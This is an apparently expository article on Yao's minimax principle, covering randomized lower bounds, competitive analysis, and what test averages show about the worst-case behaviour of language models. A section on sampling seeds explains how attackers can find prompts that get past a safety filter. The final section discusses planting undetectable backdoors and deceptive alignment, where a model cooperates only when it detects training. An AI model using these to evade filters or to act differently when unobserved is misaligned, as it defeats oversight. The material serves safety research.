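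The argument works only if every shuffle leaves the set of available algorithms unchanged. In the box problem with box 3 locked, swapping the boxes would change which opening orders are possible. In that problem, the uniform distribution gave a lower bound of only 2, while the game value was 7/3.

### A bound from 2026

*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the number of function values an algorithm needs to find the minimum of a convex function. The function has a limited slope and is defined on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each query returns the function's exact value at one point but not its slope there, which is what "zeroth-order" means. With probability at least 1/2, the algorithm must return a point whose value is within ε of the minimum.

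Methods that use slopes need on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the dimension d. The known methods that use only values need on the order of d/ε² queries, or about d² if that is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier lower bounds for randomized algorithms using only values were smaller by a factor of d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the old lower bound is 100 queries and the best known method uses a million. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches the known methods up to logarithmic factors, so the extra factor of d is unavoidable.

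The hard distribution draws k random vectors and defines f(x) as the largest of the k inner products of x with these vectors. The largest of k numbers is at least their average, so f can be very low only at points roughly opposite in direction to the sum of the hidden vectors. Most of the proof concerns how much an algorithm can learn about that sum from a single function value. With fewer than about dk/log k queries, every deterministic algorithm misses the minimum by more than a constant times 1/√k with probability at least 3/4. A randomized algorithm with the same budget therefore fails on some function with probability at least 3/4, which exceeds the allowed 1/2. Setting k close to the smaller of d and 1/ε² gives the theorem.

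Kerger, working independently, had obtained a bound of order d²/log d for deterministic algorithms at one level of accuracy. His adversary constructs the function as the queries arrive, keeping it consistent with its earlier answers. A deterministic algorithm's queries are predictable, so the adversary could have fixed the whole function in advance. A randomized algorithm's queries depend on its random choices, and each set of queries would lead to a different function. As Zhang and colleagues point out, such a construction doesn't produce a common hard distribution, so Yao's principle can't be applied.

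*Lower Bounds for Randomized Linear-Oracle Optimization over Strongly Convex Sets* (2026) relates three quantities that are easy to mix up here:

best deterministic average under D ≤ best randomized worst case ≤ best deterministic worst case

A lower bound on the expected cost of every deterministic algorithm under one input distribution is also a lower bound on the worst-case expected cost of every randomized algorithm. A lower bound on the worst-case cost of deterministic algorithms doesn't carry over in this way. In paging with a cache of k = 4 pages and five pages in total, the best achievable ratio is 2.08 for deterministic algorithms on the hardest distribution, 2.08 for randomized algorithms in the worst case, and 4 for deterministic algorithms in the worst case.

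### What the equality adds

All these proofs use only the easy direction, which by itself does not guarantee that every problem has a distribution D that gives the true bound.

Whenever the conditions of Yao's equality hold, a hardest distribution gives a lower bound that exactly matches the worst-case performance of the best possible randomized algorithm. So if a proved lower bound is below the best known algorithm's upper bound, either a better algorithm exists or the proof needs a harder distribution or a sharper analysis. The equality doesn't show how to find a hardest distribution, though. Symmetry supplies one for sorting, but Zhang and colleagues had to design theirs.

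### Bad averages transfer to learned systems

Suppose that every deterministic learned system in some class, such as all networks with a given design and size, fails with probability at least p on inputs drawn from D. Then every randomized system built from that class has an input on which it fails with probability at least p, where the probability is now over the system's random choices with the input held fixed. Sampling the output at random, or picking one of several networks at random for each query, therefore can't bring the worst-case failure rate below p.

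Some theorems supply such a premise. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied a single layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The prompt contains two tables, followed by a question that combines them. For example, one table lists each person's mother, the other lists each mother's profession, and the question is "What is the profession of John's mother?" Each table has n entries, and each entry has n possible values.

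In such a layer, attention heads bring information from the rest of the prompt to the position where the answer is formed. Each head computes a weighted average, so the professions table can affect the answer only through a short list of numbers per head. With 8 heads, 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, those lists hold 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. Writing down an arbitrary table takes n log₂ n bits, or about 21,900 for n = 2,000, which leaves a shortfall of about 13,600 bits. The theorem then implies that, over random tables and questions, every layer of this size is wrong with probability at least 13,600/(3 × 21,900), or about 21%. By Yao's principle, a randomized layer of this size also has some prompt on which it is wrong at least about 21% of the time.

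This result is narrow, because the formula never gives more than 1/3 and deployed models have many layers. Peng and colleagues suspect that the weakness carries over to deeper models, but they prove this theorem only for one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats several layers by constructing sets of inputs for which part of the computation gives the same result. Transferring a particular failure rate from that kind of argument would still require an error probability under some distribution.

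Results that seem to cover all models can have important exceptions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the errors of any base model (a language model after its first stage of training). If 20% of the facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of such facts. But a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because its bound is weaker for models whose probabilities match the training text badly. The 20% figure therefore applies to models that fit their training text well, and a developer can avoid it by building a model that fits the text badly.

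Benchmarks are much further from establishing the premise, which concerns every row in the class. If twenty leading models each fail on 90% of a benchmark's questions, that is evidence about only twenty rows of the table. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with four options each has a 2,000-bit answer key, which a network with billions of weights can easily store. Some network of that size therefore gets every question right, whether or not anyone has trained it. The lowest failure rate in the class is then 0, so the transfer gives no bound. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem because their distribution draws new tables for every prompt, and there are far too many possible tables for a network to have stored the answers.

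## When does the equality weaken or fail?

The finite proof of Yao's equality assumes a table with finitely many rows and columns, an expected cost that is an ordinary weighted average, and an adversary who can't see the algorithm's coin flips. Many real problems violate one of these conditions. Lower bounds from the easy direction usually still hold, sometimes with a worse constant, but the hardest input distribution may no longer give the true worst-case cost.

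### Infinitely many algorithms and inputs

Suppose there are infinitely many boxes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Algorithm a opens the first a boxes and then stops. Its cost is 0 if it finds the prize and 1 if it doesn't. This is the game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger wins, with ties going to the algorithm's designer.

If the designer goes first and announces a probability distribution over limits, the adversary can find a box so far along that the algorithm reaches it less than 1% of the time. Hiding the prize there makes the algorithm fail at least 99% of the time. The same works for any percentage, so every randomized algorithm has a worst-case cost of 1. If the adversary goes first and announces a distribution over boxes, the designer can choose a limit so high that the prize lies beyond it with probability below 1%, or below any other positive number. The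 left side of Yao's equality is therefore 1 and the right side is 0. (With infinite sets a best choice may not exist, so "min" and "max" here mean the values that the players can get arbitrarily close to.)

The easy direction still holds, since 0 is less than 1. Its proof requires that averaging over coin flips and inputs give the same result in either order, which is true for infinite sums as long as no cost is negative.

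*A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) lists conditions under which the equality holds, based on Sion's generalization of von Neumann's theorem. Each player must be able to mix any two of their options. The cost must be continuous, or at least not jump in the wrong direction. At least one player's set of options must be compact, which in ordinary finite-dimensional space means closed and bounded. The distributions over a finite set of inputs form a compact set, so the equality holds for finitely many inputs even if there are infinitely many algorithms.

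In the endless row of boxes, neither player's set of distributions is compact, because probability can shift to ever higher numbers. Capping either player's choices restores the equality. With only 1,000 boxes, the designer sets the limit at 1,000 and both sides of the equality are 0. With infinitely many boxes but no algorithm allowed to open more than 1,000, the adversary uses box 1,001 and both sides are 1.

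Another repair is to add an algorithm that searches without a limit. It finds the prize wherever it is, so both sides are 0, and the designer's set is now compact. This repair depends on the cost being continuous. If the rules counted "no limit" as a failure, the cost on any given box would be 0 for all sufficiently high limits but 1 with no limit. The new algorithm would not help the designer, and the two sides would be 1 and 0 again.

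A language model with a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts. The equality therefore holds for a class of such models even if one treats their weights as real numbers, which makes the number of rows infinite.

In *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future*, Mikkelsen (2015) points out that online problems are almost always infinite games because the request sequence can have any length. A lower bound on randomized algorithms then need not come from any input distribution. Mikkelsen calls a problem compact if a family of distributions, each over finitely many sequences, gives lower bounds arbitrarily close to the best possible one. Paging with a finite set of pages is compact in this sense, which is different from the topological condition above.

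Mikkelsen uses this to compare randomization with hints about the future. If hard sequences drawn independently can be joined into one long sequence whose objective value is roughly the sum of the parts' values, a small number of hints must be spread over many rounds and hardly helps in most of them. For compact problems of this kind, under a mild limit on the number of inputs, a randomized algorithm can get arbitrarily close to a given competitive ratio exactly when a deterministic algorithm can do so with a number of hint bits that grows more slowly than the input. For paging, beating the ratio H_k takes a number of hint bits proportional to the length of the sequence. One direction of the proof needs a hard distribution to exist, which the easy half of Yao's principle doesn't guarantee. Bin packing sequences provably can't be joined in this way, and a constant number of hint bits is enough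 to beat every randomized algorithm for that problem.

### Errors and running time together

The equality is exact when the budget is fixed and the cost is the error rate, and also when the algorithm never errs and the cost is its running time. In both cases, every row of the table satisfies the restriction by itself. The equality is no longer guaranteed when the algorithm may err with probability ε and the cost is its expected running time, because a mixture of rows can satisfy the error limit even if some of its rows don't.

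In the smallest example, an algorithm has to report a one-bit input. Reading the bit takes one query and guessing takes none. If the permitted error is 0.2, a randomized algorithm can read the bit with probability 0.6 and otherwise guess with a fair coin. It errs with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on each input and makes 0.6 queries in expectation. If the bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a deterministic algorithm that doesn't read it is wrong half the time, so one with an error of at most 0.2 has to make one query. This deterministic minimum of 1 is therefore not a lower bound for randomized algorithms with the same permitted error.

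Yao's 1977 paper gives a corrected inequality for this case without a proof, according to *Yao's Minimax Principle on Monte Carlo Algorithms*, a discussion on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer science. Let R be a randomized algorithm that errs with probability at most ε on every input, with ε no larger than 1/2. Then for every input distribution D:

**½ × min { c(a, D) : a errs with probability at most 2ε under D } ≤ max over x of c(R, x)**

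So the deterministic algorithms get twice the error allowance, and the bound is half their cost. One of the replies in the discussion has a short proof:

1. R errs with probability at most ε on every input, so it also does when the input comes from D.
2. This error probability is an average over the deterministic algorithms that R mixes. By Markov's inequality, R gives a total probability of at least 1/2 to algorithms that err with probability at most 2ε under D. (If more than half the weight were on algorithms above 2ε, the average would be above ε.)
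3. Each of those algorithms costs at least the minimum in the formula, so R's average cost under D is at least half that minimum. Its cost on the worst input is at least as high as its average.

In the one-bit problem, a deterministic algorithm with the doubled error allowance of 0.4 still has to read the bit, so the lower bound is 0.5 expected reads, while the true minimum is 0.6. As ε rises towards 1/4, the true minimum falls towards 0.5 and the bound stays at 0.5, so the factor of ½ can't be improved in general.

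An algorithm can also save queries on larger problems by sometimes guessing instead of reading the input. Ben-David and Blais consider the parity of n bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. An algorithm that never reads all n bits can do no better than guess. But one that reads all n bits with probability 0.1 and guesses otherwise is right 55% of the time on every input, and for n = 1,000 it reads only 100 bits on average. The gap matters most at accuracies close to guessing. For a fixed error limit such as 1/3, Vereshchagin showed that some distribution makes a problem hard, to within a constant factor, even when both the number of queries and the error are averaged over that distribution.

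Quantum algorithms have no obvious deterministic counterpart, so de Graaf and de Wolf compare general quantum algorithms with those that are right with certainty on two thirds of the inputs, weighted by the hardest distribution. If the second kind must also give a fixed answer on every other input, the number of queries the two kinds need can differ exponentially. Without that requirement, the two numbers agree up to a constant factor for functions that depend only on how many input bits are 1.

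### A distribution can be hard at one error rate and easy at another

The hardest distribution depends on the permitted error. Suppose 60% of the questions in a yes/no test have the answer "yes". Getting 95% of them right may be very hard, but answering "yes" every time gets 60% right.

For yes/no problems, it helps to measure an algorithm's success by its bias γ, defined so that the algorithm is right with probability (1 + γ)/2. The bias is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Yao's theorem gives a hardest distribution for each γ separately. Ben-David and Blais asked whether a single distribution could be hardest for every γ.

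Taken literally, the answer is no. In their counterexample, the first bit of the input determines the question. If it is 0, the algorithm has to find the parity of the next m bits, and if it is 1, it has to find the majority value among another m² bits. Let m = 101, so that the majority question covers 10,201 bits. In the worst case, being right with probability 2/3 takes on the order of 10,000 reads because of the majority question, and any bias at all takes about 100 because of the parity question. Now consider any single distribution:

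- If it ever asks the majority question, two reads are enough for a tiny bias. The algorithm reads the first bit. If the question is majority, it reads one random bit and reports it, which is right slightly more than half the time. If the question is parity, it guesses.
- If it never asks the majority question, 101 reads are enough to be right every time.

No distribution therefore forces the full worst-case cost at both levels.

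Ben-David and Blais prove a slightly weaker result. Let R(f) be the number of reads needed to compute f with error at most 1/3 on every input. There is a single distribution under which, for every γ, an algorithm with bias γ needs at least a constant times γ²R(f) reads. The factor γ² appears because it takes a majority vote over about 1/γ² runs to turn a bias of γ into an error of at most 1/3. In the counterexample, the bound for a bias of 0.01 is about one read, up to the constant, which is consistent with the two-read strategy. The distribution must also make "yes" and "no" equally likely, because otherwise an algorithm could get a positive bias without reading anything.

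They wanted such a distribution for problems made of many copies of a smaller one. Suppose a hard distribution produces a trivial input 1% of the time. That hardly matters for one copy. But if an algorithm receives 300 copies that are guaranteed to have the same answer, there is a 95% chance that at least one is trivial, and the algorithm only has to find that one.

One of the two new ideas in Ben-David and Blais's proof is to divide an algorithm's resource use by a score that measures its success. Earlier versions of the principle fixed the budget and studied the error, fixed the error and studied the budget, or added the two together with weights. Resource use and score are each bilinear, which means that mixing two algorithms or two input distributions averages them in proportion. Their ratio isn't bilinear, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover it. But a mixture's ratio always lies between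 the ratios of its parts. For example, if one algorithm uses 10 units for a score of 0.5 and another uses 30 for a score of 0.1, their ratios are 20 and 300. An equal mixture uses 20 units for a score of 0.3, so its ratio is about 67. Sion's theorem needs only this weaker property. It follows that, on some input distribution, every algorithm's ratio is at least a certain value v. That one distribution therefore gives the bound resource use ≥ v × score at every level of success.

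The other idea is the choice of score. Bias itself doesn't work well, because a low bias is too cheap. If an algorithm is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine runs raises its bias only from 0.2 to 0.47, at nine times the cost. The square of the bias would grow at the right rate, but squares don't average in proportion. Ben-David and Blais instead let the algorithm output a probability, as a weather forecaster does, and give it the score

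**1 − √((1 − q)/q)**

where q is the probability it gave to the true answer. A forecast of 1/2 scores 0 and full confidence in the right answer scores 1. Giving the truth a probability of 0.9 scores 0.67, and giving it 0.1 scores −2. The rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability.

The algorithm that is right 60% of the time can put a probability of 0.6 on its answer, for an expected score of 0.020. In general, a bias of γ gives an expected score of at least γ²/2. The square comes from the scoring rule, so no average has to be squared. Multiplying the odds from the forecasts of nine independent runs raises the expected score to 0.168, more than eight times the score from one run. Each score falls short of 1 by the square root of the odds against the truth, so the expected shortfalls of independent runs multiply, and k runs turn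 an expected score of s into 1 − (1 − s)^k. Repetition therefore raises resource use and score at nearly the same rate until the score is close to 1. The best worst-case ratio of resource use to score is then within a constant factor of R(f), and the distribution that forces this ratio gives the theorem.

### Averages of ratios

Competitive analysis divides an algorithm's cost by the optimal cost. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs. On one, the algorithm's cost is 10 and the optimal cost is 1. On the other, both costs are 100. The ratios are 10 and 1, so the average ratio is 5.5. But the algorithm's average cost is 55 and the average optimal cost is 50.5, so the ratio of the averages is about 1.09.

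The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the two ratios, with weights proportional to the optimal costs, so the input with the larger optimal cost gets 100/101 of the weight. Neither figure can exceed the worst ratio, 10, so either can serve as a lower bound. Hartline and Johnsen (2023), in *Extension of Minimax for Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, prove that both kinds of average give valid bounds in Yao's method. They recommend the ratio of averages because it is easier to work with. Once the input distribution is fixed, the average optimum is constant, so the best algorithm is the one with the best average performance.

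Problems about earnings instead of costs have a trap, because the algorithm's performance is then in the denominator. Suppose the optimum earns 10 on both inputs:

| Algorithm | Earns on input 1 | Earns on input 2 | Average of optimum ÷ earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Each deterministic algorithm has an average ratio of 5.5. But an algorithm that picks one of them at random expects to earn 5.5 on either input, so its ratio is only 10/5.5, or about 1.82. The average ratio of 5.5 is therefore not a lower bound for randomized algorithms judged by their expected earnings. The ratio of averages is 10/5.5 for both a₁ and a₂, which is exactly the right bound. This doesn't contradict Hartline and Johnsen's theorem, which has the same class of algorithms on both sides. The error comes from combining an average of ratios with the usual step from randomized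 to deterministic algorithms. That step is safe for either kind of average when the algorithm's cost is in the numerator.

### What the adversary sees

The adversary in Yao's theorem is oblivious. An adaptive adversary instead chooses each part of the input after seeing what the algorithm has done so far.

In paging with a cache of 100 pages and 101 pages in total, the marking algorithm's competitive ratio of 5.19 holds only against an oblivious adversary. An adaptive adversary can see which page the algorithm has just evicted and request it, so the ratio is at least 100, as it is for deterministic algorithms.

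Ben-David, Borodin, Karp, Tardos and Wigderson proved in 1994 that this holds in general for the strongest kind of adaptive adversary, which reacts to the algorithm's actions and then compares the algorithm's cost with the optimum for the finished sequence. (This is a different Ben-David.) If some randomized algorithm has competitive ratio α against every such adversary, some deterministic algorithm does too.

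The reason is that neither player can hide anything, as in chess. In a problem with a fixed number of requests and finitely many possible actions, the adversary makes a request, the algorithm acts, and the adversary sees the action before making the next request. The algorithm wins if its final cost is within the allowed ratio α. Working backwards from the end shows that one of the two players can force a win without tossing coins. If that player were the adversary, it would win however the algorithm's coins fell, and no randomized algorithm could have ratio α. So if a randomized algorithm has ratio α, some deterministic algorithm does too.

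The same five researchers also considered an adversary of intermediate strength, which sees the algorithm's actions but must serve each of its own requests before making the next. If an algorithm has ratio c against this adversary, and some algorithm has ratio d against an oblivious one, then the first algorithm has ratio at most c × d against the strongest adversary. In the paging example, d is 5.19 and no algorithm has a ratio below 100 against the strongest adversary. So c is at least about 19.3, which means that even this weaker form of adaptivity removes most of the benefit of randomization.

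Yao's equality still holds against adaptive adversaries when the problem has bounded length, but it applies to a larger table. Each column is now a strategy, a rule that determines the next request after each possible history, and bounded length keeps the number of strategies finite. The game value can be much higher for this table. A lower bound proved with an ordinary input distribution remains valid against adaptive adversaries, but it can be far too low, as 5.19 is for paging.

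### Fixed, reused and visible seeds

Whether random sampling protects a language model depends on who knows the seed of its random number generator and how often the seed changes. Suppose a filter misses each harmful prompt on 1% of seeds.

If the system draws a fresh, hidden seed for every query and a prompt has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends it 1,000 times succeeds about 10 times. This matches the setting of Yao's theorem, where the 1% is an expected cost on a single input.

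If the operator fixes the seed once and reuses it, the system is a single row of the table, and each prompt gets through either every time or never. If the seed is secret, an attacker's first attempt still has a 1% chance of getting through, but the attacker can learn from the results. If different wordings get through independently, the attacker needs to try about 100 on average to find one that works. That wording then works every time, including for anyone the attacker shares it with.

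If an attacker has a copy of the model and can see the seed before choosing a prompt, they can search offline, and the first prompt they send may already succeed. The attacker picks the worst column separately for each row, so the system's expected cost is the average of the rows' largest entries. That average can't be lower than the smallest of those entries, so some deterministic system in the same class does at least as well. In the unlocked box problem, revealing the seed first raises the cost from 2 back to 3. Publishing a seed after the reply does no harm as long as the system never uses it again.

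A user in a conversation can adapt to some extent even if every seed is fresh and hidden, because the user reads each sampled reply before writing the next message. The theorem about the strongest adversary has limited bearing here, because the deterministic algorithm it guarantees can be any function from the history to the next action, and networks of a given size may be unable to compute that function. Still, the columns of the table are now strategies for the whole conversation, and a test set of messages written in advance includes none of the strategies that react to the replies.

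## What does a good average on a test distribution show about the worst input?

A good average on a test does not establish a bound on a learned system's cost on every input, even if the test is built from the hardest inputs available. Under Yao's equality, the best worst-case cost equals the best average-case cost under the hardest distribution. Inferring such a bound from this equality involves two errors, either of which invalidates the argument.

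### Two errors

The first error is to apply the equality to a particular system. The equality is between the best values that a class of algorithms can reach. In the unlocked box problem, for example, opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 takes two boxes on average under the hardest distribution, which is the best possible average, but it takes three when the prize is in box 3.

If a system fails on 1% of inputs drawn from a hardest distribution, the game value is at most 1%, so some randomized algorithm built from the class fails at most 1% of the time on every input. But that algorithm could be a mixture of thousands of networks that nobody has trained, and the tested system still fails every time on some inputs.

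A hardest distribution can also give some inputs zero probability. In the locked-box problem, the adversary's best distribution never puts the prize in box 2. A program with a bug that appears only when the prize is in that box could still have the best possible average on this distribution, 7/3.

The second error is to assume that the test distribution is the hardest one. In the unlocked problem with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the order 1, 2, 3 is the best choice and averages 1.3. That average is below both the game value of 2 and the order's worst case of 3.

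In *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020) discuss a system that other researchers had trained to assign advertising slots, as they arrive, to advertisers with limited budgets. The training used hand-made distributions known to be hard for this problem. Zuzic and colleagues report that the system did well on those inputs but was not robust to different ones, including much easier ones. They also don't claim to have certified their own network's worst case by experiment, because that would require evaluating it on all inputs of all sizes.

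### From an average to a single input

An average does put a limit on the failure rate for each input. Let e be a system's average failure rate under the test distribution D, and let D(x) be the probability that a test case is x. The input x contributes D(x) × c(R, x) to the average, and no other input contributes a negative amount. Therefore:

**c(R, x) ≤ e / D(x)**

Suppose a chatbot fails on one test prompt in a million, and one test prompt in a thousand is the same greeting. The chatbot then fails on that greeting at most once in a thousand attempts. If it is deterministic, it either always fails on the greeting or never does, so this bound implies that it never does.

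The bound is the best possible from e and D(x) alone, because all of the failures might be on x. It is useless when D(x) is no larger than e, since a failure rate can't exceed 1. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 1/e inputs can have a probability above e. An average failure rate of one in a million therefore limits the failure rate on fewer than a million individual inputs.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ prompts of exactly 50 tokens. If they were all equally likely, the average failure rate would have to be below 10⁻²³⁵ to give a useful bound on the failure rate for any single prompt. Real prompts are far from equally likely, which makes the bound tighter for common prompts and even looser for the others.

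The same calculation works for groups of inputs. If 2% of the test prompts are in Portuguese and the overall failure rate is 0.1%, the failure rate on the Portuguese prompts is at most 5%. The calculation also covers modest differences between the test and actual use. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the failure rate in the test. The extreme case is an attacker who sends only one prompt x, which makes the factor 1/D(x).

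### When every test passes

Testers have to estimate e. If they draw n cases independently from D, a system with failure rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

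Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail about 30,000 times daily, if its users' prompts resembled those in the test.

After n tests without a failure, e could be as high as 3/n, so the per-input bound is informative only for inputs with a probability above 3/n. The sample would include such an input more than three times on average and miss it less than 5% of the time, so the bound covers only inputs that the testers have probably tried already. Extending it to one of 10²³⁵ equally likely prompts would take more than 10²³⁵ tests.

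The same statistics apply when the prompt stays fixed and only the model's own sampling varies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one prompt. If none of n responses is harmful, the upper limit on c(R, x) for that single x is about 5.3/n at 99% confidence. The result also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours the most likely tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.0, with the same prompt.

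When no response in the sample is harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero. Nazeri and colleagues raise this limit by searching the tree of possible responses and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability of harm is at least this sum, however they conduct the search. An upper limit is much harder to get this way, because the search would have to find harmless responses that account for nearly all of the probability, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

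*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs are in many cases rare under a "safe" model's output distribution but would still occur at the scale of deployment. The randomness there again comes from the model's sampling. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead have each model always pick its most likely token, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. They point out that testing on a fixed distribution of prompts measures how common a behaviour is but loses precision when the behaviour is rare. Automated searches for bad prompts find extreme failures but don't show how probable those failures are.

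Eshra and colleagues' method gets around the 3/n limit for behaviour that comes in degrees, such as overlong responses. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce long responses, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a tenth of those produce extreme ones, the probability of an extreme response is one in a thousand. They estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten models with public weights, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got extremely long responses from all of them.

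The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model, so Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures and warn against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs milder cases that lead towards the severe ones, and a system that behaves normally on everything except one exact phrase provides none.

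### The universal distribution

Under a uniform distribution over N inputs, the per-input bound is N times the average, so it weakens quickly as inputs get longer. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) studies the universal distribution, for which the multiplier does not grow with input length. Under this distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is within a constant factor of that algorithm's worst-case running time. The theorem applies to each algorithm individually, so the first of the two errors doesn't arise.

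To define the distribution, let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. (The programs are in a fixed language in which each program marks its own end.) The universal distribution gives x a probability of

**m(x) = 2^(−K(x))**

with any leftover probability assigned to an "undefined" outcome. Strings with a simple pattern are therefore much more probable than strings without one. A short program can print a thousand items in sorted order, whereas nearly every other ordering needs a program of roughly 8,530 bits. Quicksort in its simplest form is slow on sorted lists, so its average time under m grows like n² instead of n log n.

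The general proof depends on the fact that an algorithm's worst input is easy to describe if one already has the algorithm:

1. Take an algorithm A and an input length n. A program can run A on every input of length n and print the first one with the highest cost.
2. This program contains A's code, the number n and some fixed instructions. Once n is given, the worst input therefore has a description only slightly longer than A's.
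3. Let ℓ be the length of A's shortest description. Among inputs of length n, the worst one has a probability of at least 2^(−(ℓ + k)), where k is a constant that depends on neither A nor n.
4. By the per-input bound, the worst-case cost is at most 2^(ℓ + k) times the average cost.

The argument isn't specific to running time. It works for errors too, as long as a program can check the answers.

There are two obstacles to using this distribution as a test. The first is that no algorithm can compute it. We can approximate m(x) from below by running more and more programs and noting which ones print x. But a shorter program that is still running might later print x, and there is no general way to tell whether it will.

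Every computable distribution D has this problem for some algorithm, so a cleverer definition cannot avoid it. Consider an algorithm that first takes t steps to find the least likely n-bit input under D. If its own input is that one, it runs for another 2ⁿ × t steps. Otherwise it stops. The least likely of the 2ⁿ inputs has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the extra steps add at most t to the average. The average running time is therefore at most about 2t, while the worst-case running time is more than 2ⁿ × t, so no constant bounds the ratio between them for every n.

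The algorithm in this argument must run long enough to compute D, so the argument doesn't rule out a practical distribution that has the property for a class of faster algorithms. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, proved that no distribution computable in polynomial time has the property for the class of superlinear algorithms, meaning those that may take more time than a fixed multiple of the input's length.

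The other obstacle is the size of the constant, which grows exponentially with the length of the algorithm's description. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write down. If it can't be compressed much, the constant in the proof has about 34 billion digits. For prompts of 50 tokens, the uniform distribution gives a multiplier of only 10²³⁵. The proof's constant is smaller than the uniform multiplier only for prompts longer than about 7 billion tokens.

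Li and Vitanyi argue from their theorem that worst-case cost matters more in practice than uniform averages suggest, because real inputs often come from simple computable processes, which m models better than the uniform distribution does. This is convincing for sorting, because sorted lists are simple and common. It is less clear for networks, where a bad prompt might be simple only relative to the weights. A short program that had the weights could find such a prompt by searching, but the prompt would look like random text to anyone without them. Testers with access to the weights can run this search, but they would then be looking for the worst input directly rather than relying on an average.

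### Functions that differ on a few inputs

The time-wasting algorithm above is artificial, but people can deliberately build a similar flaw, called a backdoor, into a machine-learning model. A backdoor makes the model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. If the altered model and the original disagree on inputs with a total probability of ε, then n independent tests include a disagreement with probability at most nε. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and 10,000 tests, that is at most one chance in 100,000. If the tests include no disagreement, the two models get the same score.

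Since the average is no help, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can detect a backdoor at the moment when someone uses it. They define a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger.
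3. The attacker chooses another function from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may disagree with f only on inputs with a total probability of at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender also receives a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

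Choosing the trigger at random greatly helps the defender. An attacker who could choose it freely could make the original and altered functions mirror images of each other, so the defender could not tell which was which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's highest achievable confidence is 1 minus an amount proportional to the VC dimension times ε, or one half if that is larger.

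The defender evaluates the function on a sample of random inputs, uses a learning algorithm to predict the function's output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses every altered input, but large enough for the learning algorithm to predict well. Both are possible only if ε is well below 1 divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000, ε = 10⁻⁶, and the constants in the published proof sketch, the defender's error is at most about 1.5%.

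That method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever the class can be learned fast. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence is faster than learning, because the defender runs the tree once and checks whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

A larger class contains every Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) whose size is polynomial in the length of its input. Under two cryptographic assumptions, however, no polynomial-time method wins noticeably more than half the time for this class, even if the altered circuit differs from the original on a single input. This holds although the defender has the whole circuit and, half the time, the trigger.

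Christiano and colleagues also summarise an earlier cryptographic result from *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022). It shows that an attacker can alter a model so that no efficient tester who can only query it will find an input on which it differs from the original.

These theorems show what a deliberate attacker could do, but not how often ordinary training produces anything similar. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, D is the training distribution and the trigger is an input on which the system doesn't cooperate.

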